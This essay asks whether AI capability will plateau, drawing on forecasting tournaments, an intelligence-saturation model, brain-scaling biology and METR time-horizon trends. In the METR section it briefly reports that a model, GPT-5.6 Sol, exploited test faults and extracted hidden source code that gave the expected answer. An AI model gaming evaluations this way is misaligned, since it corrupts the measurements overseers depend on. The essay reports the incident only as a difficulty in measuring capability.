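The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
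| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores use logarithms of probability. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3 per cent higher.

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the latest gap is far too small to show who is better. In spring, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation between questions, it would take roughly 19,000 questions to establish a true lead of 0.26. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance.

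A tie could mean that both teams have extracted nearly everything the available information allows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, predicted that AI won't forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, because those people are already near the limit set by chance. A tie could also mean that the bots have caught up with the professionals and are still improving. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

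Results from another contest, ForecastBench, are inconclusive. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts were from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasting, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that AI systems may simply follow market prices.

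Dominus (2026) tested this in *The Copier Line* on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, where both people and AI systems had seen the current price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than that price. After correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better, though the superforecasters and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came close. Forecasters who start from the same price and adjust it slightly will get similar scores, even if they are all far from the best possible forecast.

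Combining forecasts would be a better test. If both teams have used all the available information, averaging their forecasts should bring almost no improvement, so an average that clearly beats both would show that neither has reached the limit. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, which suggests that single bots leave some information unused. However, the difference is within the noise, and adding many weaker bots made the results worse.

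Long-range questions would also help, because a ceiling on forecasting accuracy three months ahead need not apply three years ahead. Steady profits from betting against market prices would help too. The forecasting company FutureSearch made 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but one company's profit over three months could easily be luck.

On balance, AI seems somewhat more likely than not to overtake the top human forecasters. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, the first that an AI had won. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that forecasting bots still fail to read some web pages that people can read, a flaw that should be fairly easy to fix. But in Metaculus's summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and fixing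 the bots' flaws might improve their forecasts only a little if most of the remaining error is due to chance.

### When physical inputs hold back output

Even unlimited ability might not produce unlimited results. Konrad Kording, an AI researcher, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, built a model of this idea, which they call intelligence saturation. In Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the economy's output Y depends on physical production P, such as the work of machines, kitchens and classrooms, and on intelligence production I, meaning any work that could be done remotely:

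Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the physical part. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When this elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ equal to −2/3.

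As an invented example, let τ be one half, keep P at 1 and increase I:

| Intelligence input | Output, elasticity 0.6 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.79 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.6, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, so output approaches a ceiling of Y = τ^(1/ρ) × P. In the example, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1.5), or 2.83. The first tenfold increase in intelligence more than doubles output, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, intelligence can replace physical inputs well enough for output to grow without limit.

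In this model, usefulness would have a ceiling even if machines kept getting more intelligent forever. Doubling the physical input doubles the ceiling, so it is a plateau that can be raised. The ceiling is only 1.4 times the starting output when τ is 0.8, but about 6 times when τ is 0.3.

Nobody has measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work. Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from studies of labour and capital in American manufacturing because they considered capital similar to physical input and labour similar to intelligence. They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has brought modest returns so far. Among the highest earners in one study, those with higher pay had slightly lower cognitive ability. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their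 time.

This evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't test it very well. Pay at the top may depend on luck and inheritance, and the chatbots were far weaker than current systems. None of the evidence concerns minds well above the human range. The model also leaves out the possibility that smarter machines could raise P by designing better robots or factories. Kording and Marinescu do acknowledge that technology could turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity over time.

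Smith argues that the mathematician Terence Tao may seem superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but probably not when he recommends a place for lunch. There is a limit to how much better the best restaurant in town can be than the one most people would pick. Smith still expects AI to raise productivity a great deal, partly because companies can build more machine intelligence whenever they like, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate.

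### Slow feedback

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda argues that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear. He contrasts coding and mathematics with cancer research, where experiments on living systems can take years however clever the researcher is. Since people apply intelligence first where feedback is best, he expects it to help less and less with the problems that remain.

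He supports this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where many of the best physicists of the time worked, accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

But the project would have failed without the physicists, even though they accounted for a small share of the cost. Better physicists might also have reduced the largest part of the bill by finding a cheaper way to produce the uranium and plutonium. Mukunda's other example has a similar problem. The Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley, who had far more money and a more powerful engine, because they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their success shows the value of feedback, but the wind tunnel was itself a clever way to get feedback faster.

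### From closed games to open-ended problems

A board game has fixed rules and a final result, and a program can practise it millions of times a day. We might therefore learn little from superhuman play about problems without these advantages. Mathematics is a useful intermediate case because it has no highest score, and a new theorem can lead to further questions.

In June 2026, the best AI model still scored below the level of top mathematicians on a test of new research problems, getting 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Within about five months, AI had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours and, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Human ability was therefore not close to a ceiling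 in mathematics either.

The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also be made much shorter. It ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

These results don't show how much came from better reasoning and how much from the number of attempts a computer can make. Mathematics also shares an important advantage with games, since a program can check a formal proof without waiting for results from the outside world. Cancer research is just as open-ended, but its findings can't be checked that way.

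## What differences between brains say about a ceiling near human level

Machines have passed people at chess and in parts of mathematics, but the human brain could still be close to the best that evolution can build out of living cells. If so, that would give some support to Kelly's suggestion that people may already be near the limit of reason. We would also expect additional brain tissue to bring smaller and smaller gains in ability in species like ours.

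### Brain size, relative size and neuron counts

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no smarter. Larger bodies need more brain tissue because they have more muscle to control and more skin to monitor. Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another typically has a brain 8 times as heavy.

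The encephalization quotient (EQ) corrects for this:

EQ = actual brain mass / brain mass expected for an animal of that body mass

Humans have an EQ of about 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. EQ ranks humans first but is less reliable lower in the ranking. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, although apes are the more flexible thinkers. An animal's EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate its expected brain size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates.

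According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, the best predictors of primates' cognitive abilities are absolute brain size and the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The psychologist Robert Deaner led a study that supported using absolute size, but he told Grand Valley State University that some correction for body size is probably still needed, because elephants and whales have larger brains than people and he found it hard to imagine that they are smarter.

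The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead. For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), she, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues examined half the brain of one African elephant and doubled the results. The table compares the elephant with people, great apes and a whale that some of the same researchers studied later.

| | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
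|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Great apes | 0.4–0.5 kg | 20–40 billion | 8–9 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the elephant needs so many there because of its trunk. People have the most cortical neurons, followed by great apes and then elephants, which is roughly the order in which most researchers would rank their intelligence.

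Whales could change this ranking. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal studied, including humans. They counted cells under a microscope in small tissue samples and scaled up the result. The same method had earlier given an estimate of 12.8 billion cortical neurons for a minke whale.

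*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports only 3.2 billion neurons. The team broke tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. Researchers have used this second method on more than 200 species with consistent results, which favours the lower figure. But the team studied one animal, of a different species from the pilot whale, and it included Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis the higher counts would undermine if they were right.

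Birds are a problem for every measure that depends on brain size. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, put food inside a transparent tube and recorded whether great tits went round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. The birds succeeded 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as crows and apes, with brains 0.1 per cent the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, but twice the density can't make up for a thousandfold difference in volume.

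The tube may be too easy a test to separate the species. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* describes holding back a movement, the skill the tube tests, as one of the less demanding forms of mental control. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports a set of tasks given to 203 birds of 15 species. Species with larger brains were better at getting at hidden food but no better at self-control or at learning which cue led to a reward.

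Cortical neuron counts seem to be the best single predictor across mammals, but a weak one outside them. None of these comparisons can show that ability levels off near human level. For that, we would need to know how much smarter an ape is than a monkey, and a person than an ape, on one scale, which is difficult with any single measure of intelligence.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

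Within our own species, researchers can give everyone the same test questions. The first brain-scan study, of 40 students, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence, but larger studies have found much weaker correlations. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they tried many other reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

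A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain volume account for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ (0.24² = 0.058). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ of 103.6.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, set out their analysis in advance, so they could not choose the version with the most striking result. They used scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and allowed for age, sex, height and ancestry. Brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with test scores and accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in them. The test had 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites doubts about whether it measures reasoning ability well on its own. After correcting for the test's unreliability, Nave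 and colleagues estimated a correlation of up to 0.25, close to the result of the larger analysis.

In one study, people with an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, or about 2 points on an IQ scale. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres smaller than a person's. If the same relation held, the average chimpanzee would score only about 21 points below the average person, which is absurd. A slope measured among people evidently can't be extended to other species, so we can't use it to predict what a brain ten times larger could do either.

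IQ scores also don't measure how far apart people are in absolute terms. Suppose people in one population take between 1 and 100 seconds to solve a typical problem, and people in another take between 10.0 and 10.1 seconds. If each population were scored on the usual bell curve, both would have the same spread of IQ scores. So the gap between an IQ of 100 and one of 145 might be enormous or trivial on a scale that included mice and superintelligent machines.

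People draw opposite conclusions from the same IQ scores, and we can't tell from the scores which conclusion is right. If human brains differ little but human abilities differ a great deal, small improvements in a brain might bring large gains in ability. If human abilities also differ little, people might be close to a common limit, or they might just have very similar brains.

Most of the variation in intelligence must come from something other than brain volume. Scientific American describes studies in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory. Some of the remaining variation may come from small genetic faults that make neurons noisier or less well connected. If so, even the most gifted people may fall short of what a brain of their size could do.

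### How close neurons are to their limits

The best biological argument for a ceiling near human level is based on what happens when a brain gets bigger or its cells get smaller. The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. In the human cortex, communication between neurons uses four-fifths of the energy.

Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. A larger brain needs longer axons, so signals take longer to arrive unless the axons are also thicker. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

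Under that rule, signal speed grows as the square root of an axon's thickness. Suppose a brain becomes twice as wide, with eight times the volume. For signals to cross it in the same time, they must travel twice as fast, so the axons must be four times as thick. Each axon is then twice as long and has 16 times the cross-section, so it fills 32 times the space. Even if the number of these axons stayed the same, their share of the brain's volume would quadruple.

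Real brains avoid this because they have slower signals and a cortex divided into specialised areas, which need fewer long connections. Even so, wiring takes up a greater share of the volume in larger brains.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, and primates have gained a good deal this way because their neurons stay small as their brains grow. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

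But an axon can't shrink indefinitely. It carries a signal by opening channels in its wall, and random heat motion sometimes opens one too. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference, but in an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres across, it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

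Simon Laughlin, the neuroscientist whose team calculated these figures, concludes that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". Gerhard Roth, another neuroscientist, adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals share the same basic arrangement in their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Such convergence usually suggests that a design has little room left for improvement.

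The argument shows that a much better brain would need far more resources, not that it is impossible. Laughlin himself doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. It is also harder to believe that mammals have reached the best design when parrots and songbirds fit more neurons into the same brain mass than primates do. Nobody knows whether such dense packing would work in a brain as large as ours.

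### Why these limits don't carry over to machines

A machine doesn't have to pass through a birth canal, live on what it can forage or use axons. A 20-megawatt data centre draws a million times as much power as a human brain. Transistors also have a noise problem, because a single stray boron atom can change how a very small one behaves. But engineers can switch to another technology, while evolution has to modify the cells it already has. Computers have physical limits too, but those limits are far from the brain's.

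Evolution also selects for reproductive success rather than maximum intelligence. An animal benefits from extra neurons only if they help it leave more offspring than it would by spending the same food on muscle, growth or fighting disease. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, and their brains use about 9 per cent of their calories. For them, a larger brain would mean a smaller body or even more time finding food. Brains therefore stop evolving to be larger when extra neurons no longer help animals leave more offspring, which can happen long before extra neurons stop adding ability. A company that builds a machine has quite different costs and rewards, so it could stop at a far higher level of ability.

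If human brains are near a biological optimum, that is a plateau, in the sense used here, for one method, evolution working with neurons. It doesn't imply that intelligence is in the bounded regime.

### From apes to humans

A well-known argument for superintelligence also starts from brains. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives whose brains share the same general design, but humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. According to the argument, if a small biological change brought such a large gain, another small change might do the same, and intelligence can't be levelling off at the human level.

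The change does look small. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate brain and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, while chimpanzees have about three to eight times as many as macaques and baboons. If ability depended simply on the number of neurons, the step in ability from baboon to chimpanzee should have been bigger than the step from chimpanzee to human.

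Neuron numbers also vary widely between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies in which the lowest counts of cortical neurons were 7.2, 10 and 14.7 billion and the highest were 14.4, 25 and 32 billion. The studies used different methods, so the exact range is uncertain. But if the lower counts are right, some people have about as many cortical neurons as a gorilla and are still far more intelligent. Something besides the number of neurons must then account for much of the difference between the species.

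The main rival explanation is that people learn from one another, and language lets each generation build on what earlier ones knew. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no farms, writing or cities. Most of the difference between a modern city and a troop of chimpanzees appeared later, without any growth in the brain. Nave and colleagues also cite evidence that humans are not superior to other species in some mental abilities, such as working memory.

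Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to talk as people do. Some biological change made people able to speak and to learn so well from others. But that change may have been quite specific, and may have crossed a threshold rather than raised intelligence in general.

If better brains produced most of the gain, returns to intelligence were steep just below the human level. That makes them less likely to flatten suddenly just above it, but doesn't show how far the steep part extends. If culture produced most of the gain, it may have been a one-off. A machine twice as capable as a person would already have language and a store of knowledge, so it might gain much less than our ancestors did when they acquired them.

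But culture isn't evidence for a low ceiling either. If groups that share knowledge can achieve far more than any member could alone, a limit on individual brains doesn't hold groups to the same level. Machines could also share knowledge faster than people, because developers can copy a trained model in minutes, while a child needs years of schooling.

### One evolutionary history

Bigger brains and culture probably reinforced each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Animal and human innovation* reports an argument by Muthukrishna and Henrich that our exceptionally large brains result partly from feedback between social life and culture. Cooking may be an example. Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could support more neurons only because cooked food gave them more calories. She links the use of fire to the growth from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis*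 to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion in people today. Cooking is a skill that people pass on, so culture may have made the larger brain possible, and the larger brain may then have improved the culture.

To tell the causes apart, researchers would need several species that developed advanced technology independently, some with larger brains than ours and some with smaller ones. We know of only one, our own, and its brain, diet, language and way of life all changed over the same period.

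The absence of animals smarter than humans is also weak evidence for a ceiling, because the first species on a planet to ask about the limits of intelligence will usually be the smartest one there, whether the ceiling is just above it or far higher.

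## Whether trends in AI capability can tell an exponential from an S-curve

Evolution has produced only one species with advanced technology, but AI companies have released dozens of models since 2019. A forecaster can plot the models' test results against their release dates and look for a bend. The best-known such plot comes from METR, and much of the dispute over whether AI progress is exponential or S-shaped concerns it.

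### How METR measures time horizons

A percentage score can't rise exponentially for long, because it stops at 100. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, avoided this limit by measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. They timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

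METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, which take a person from less than a minute to about 30 hours. A program marks every answer. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

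Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), lists METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points give a β of about 0.81, so GPT-5 should complete roughly 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour ones. This S-curve describes a single model on tasks of different lengths, and doesn't show whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years.

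A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

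The table combines estimates from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*; Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*; and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The GPT-5 figure is higher than the original because METR has since revised its tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
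| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (early version) | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. But recent growth has been faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

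### Where the tasks run out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had to estimate its horizon by extending the fitted curve into a range with very few tasks. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. For Mythos the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

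In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that the tasks have run out only at 50 per cent success. He argues that this is a low bar and that plenty of room remains at 80 or 95 per cent. He is criticising the excitement about Mythos, but his point also suggests a way to keep measuring progress. METR reports similar growth at 50 and 80 per cent, so the shorter 80 per cent horizon could show a slowdown after the 50 per cent horizon had become too long to measure.

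Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

In November METR updated its time horizon chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models do worse where success requires judgement.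 AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A sigmoid fitted to 15 models

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

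h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. METR had said that a sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future, but in Ge and colleagues' best fit the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

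The function b(d) describes the base model's ability, and r(d) describes the ability to reason step by step before answering, which is zero for models not trained to do this. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for b and r. With sigmoids, the base model's ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

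They compared the curves by mean squared error. The last column takes the square root, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, spline (a flexible curve) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

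The comparison favours the single sigmoid, which seems to win easily. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Predicting 8 minutes instead of 4 for GPT-4 adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a two-hour horizon by 20 per cent adds 576.

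The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-component exponential becomes METR's curve when γ₂ is zero, so it could have done at least as well. It did eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons used for scoring.

They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it. They write that data alone cannot, in general, rule out either an exponential or a plateau. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

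### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues don't report the value of γ, the ceiling of their logistic curve, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's original figures, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours.

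Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, was already above that ceiling. METR added it to its results on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The later models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos, went much further, and even the lower ends of their confidence intervals are about 1.6 and 2.5 times the ceiling. METR's revised tasks raise GPT-5's horizon by about 30 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at 4.5 hours, still below the horizons of all three models.

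An exponential that doubles every seven months also failed, but its prediction was too low. METR tested Mythos seven months after GPT-5's release, so one doubling from GPT-5's revised horizon of three hours predicts six hours, but the interval for Mythos starts at 8.5 hours. Growth of tenfold a year predicts 11.5 hours, which fits.

These results rule out a ceiling of three or four hours on METR's tasks. They don't rule out a sigmoid with a higher one.

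### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Suppose a logistic curve and an exponential start at the same point, far below the logistic curve's ceiling K, and initially grow at the same rate. When the exponential reaches a fraction x of K, the logistic curve is at x/(1 + x) of K. For example, when the exponential is at 10 per cent of the ceiling, the logistic curve is at 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent. The table uses an initial doubling time of seven months.

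| Exponential, as share of ceiling | Logistic, as share of ceiling | Logistic's current doubling time | Time to inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 7.1 months | 47 months |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.7 months | 23 months |
| 25% | 20% | 8.8 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 33% | 10.5 months | 7 months |
| 100% | 50% | 14 months | Now |

Two years before the inflection point, a logistic curve and its matching exponential differ by only 9 per cent, and the logistic doesn't fall to half the exponential until the inflection point. The lower end of the interval for Mythos is about half the central estimate, so a single measurement that uncertain can't reveal the slowdown beforehand. Combining results from many models helps, but less than it might seem, because the models are all tested on the same tasks, and any faults in those tasks affect every result.

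The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. If K were ten times higher, the inflection point would come log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings later, about 23 months. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay it by less than six years. So a forecaster could predict the slowdown to within two years and still be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten.

One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. This instability also weakens the case for a true exponential. Ge and colleagues report that METR's exponential explains 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but a logistic curve still below a tenth of its ceiling would look almost as straight on a log scale.

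Data of this kind can set a minimum for the ceiling but not a maximum. Suppose capability follows a single logistic curve. If we could show that its growth rate had fallen by no more than 20 per cent, capability would be at most 20 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling would be at least five times the present level.

People who agree that AI progress will follow an S-curve can still disagree about whether it will reach superintelligence. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will follow a logistic curve and level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. One reader replied that they also expected an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human level.

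### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but denies that this tends to happen just when someone analyses the trend. He notes, for example, that the United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would stop falling, and that energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power would stop growing. He also includes a chart in which the next AI model after Ge and colleagues' paper is far above the paper's curve.

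Alexander chose cases in which people predicted a slowdown too early. Forecasts of rapid growth have also failed. For example, an exponential that Modis fitted to history predicted infinite change soon after 2021. Alexander's examples show that early predictions of a plateau can fail repeatedly, but not how often they fail.

He thinks the best way to forecast when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. He argues that someone without that understanding should use Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

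The law follows from assuming that we observe the process at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s/(T + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so T is 7. The trend then has a 22 per cent chance (2/9) of ending within two years and a 50 per cent chance of ending within seven. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, two more years would multiply a 16-hour horizon by about 11, to roughly a month of full-time work. Seven more years would double it 12 times, to about 33 working years.

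Alexander says he doesn't know what the probability distribution behind the 22 per cent would mean for AI. The figure also depends on the starting date. He applies the law to the time since a trend last changed, and there is good evidence that this one changed when reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That makes T about 1.7 years and raises the chance of another change within two years to about 55 per cent. Starting in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would lower it to 13 per cent.

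People also don't look at trends at random moments, because they pay attention to a trend when it has become dramatic, which could be near its end. And the law doesn't predict what the next change will be, so the trend might speed up.

Alexander's underlying demand seems fair. Anyone who predicts that AI will never reach a given level should either explain what will stop it or say why they don't use Lindy's law as their default. The same demand applies to anyone who predicts that AI will reach that level.

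### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids one weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison by testing curves on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to data on earlier AI models, measured how well each predicted the data for models from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

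It applied this test to four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress had accelerated on the first three. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test doesn't give a precise growth rate.

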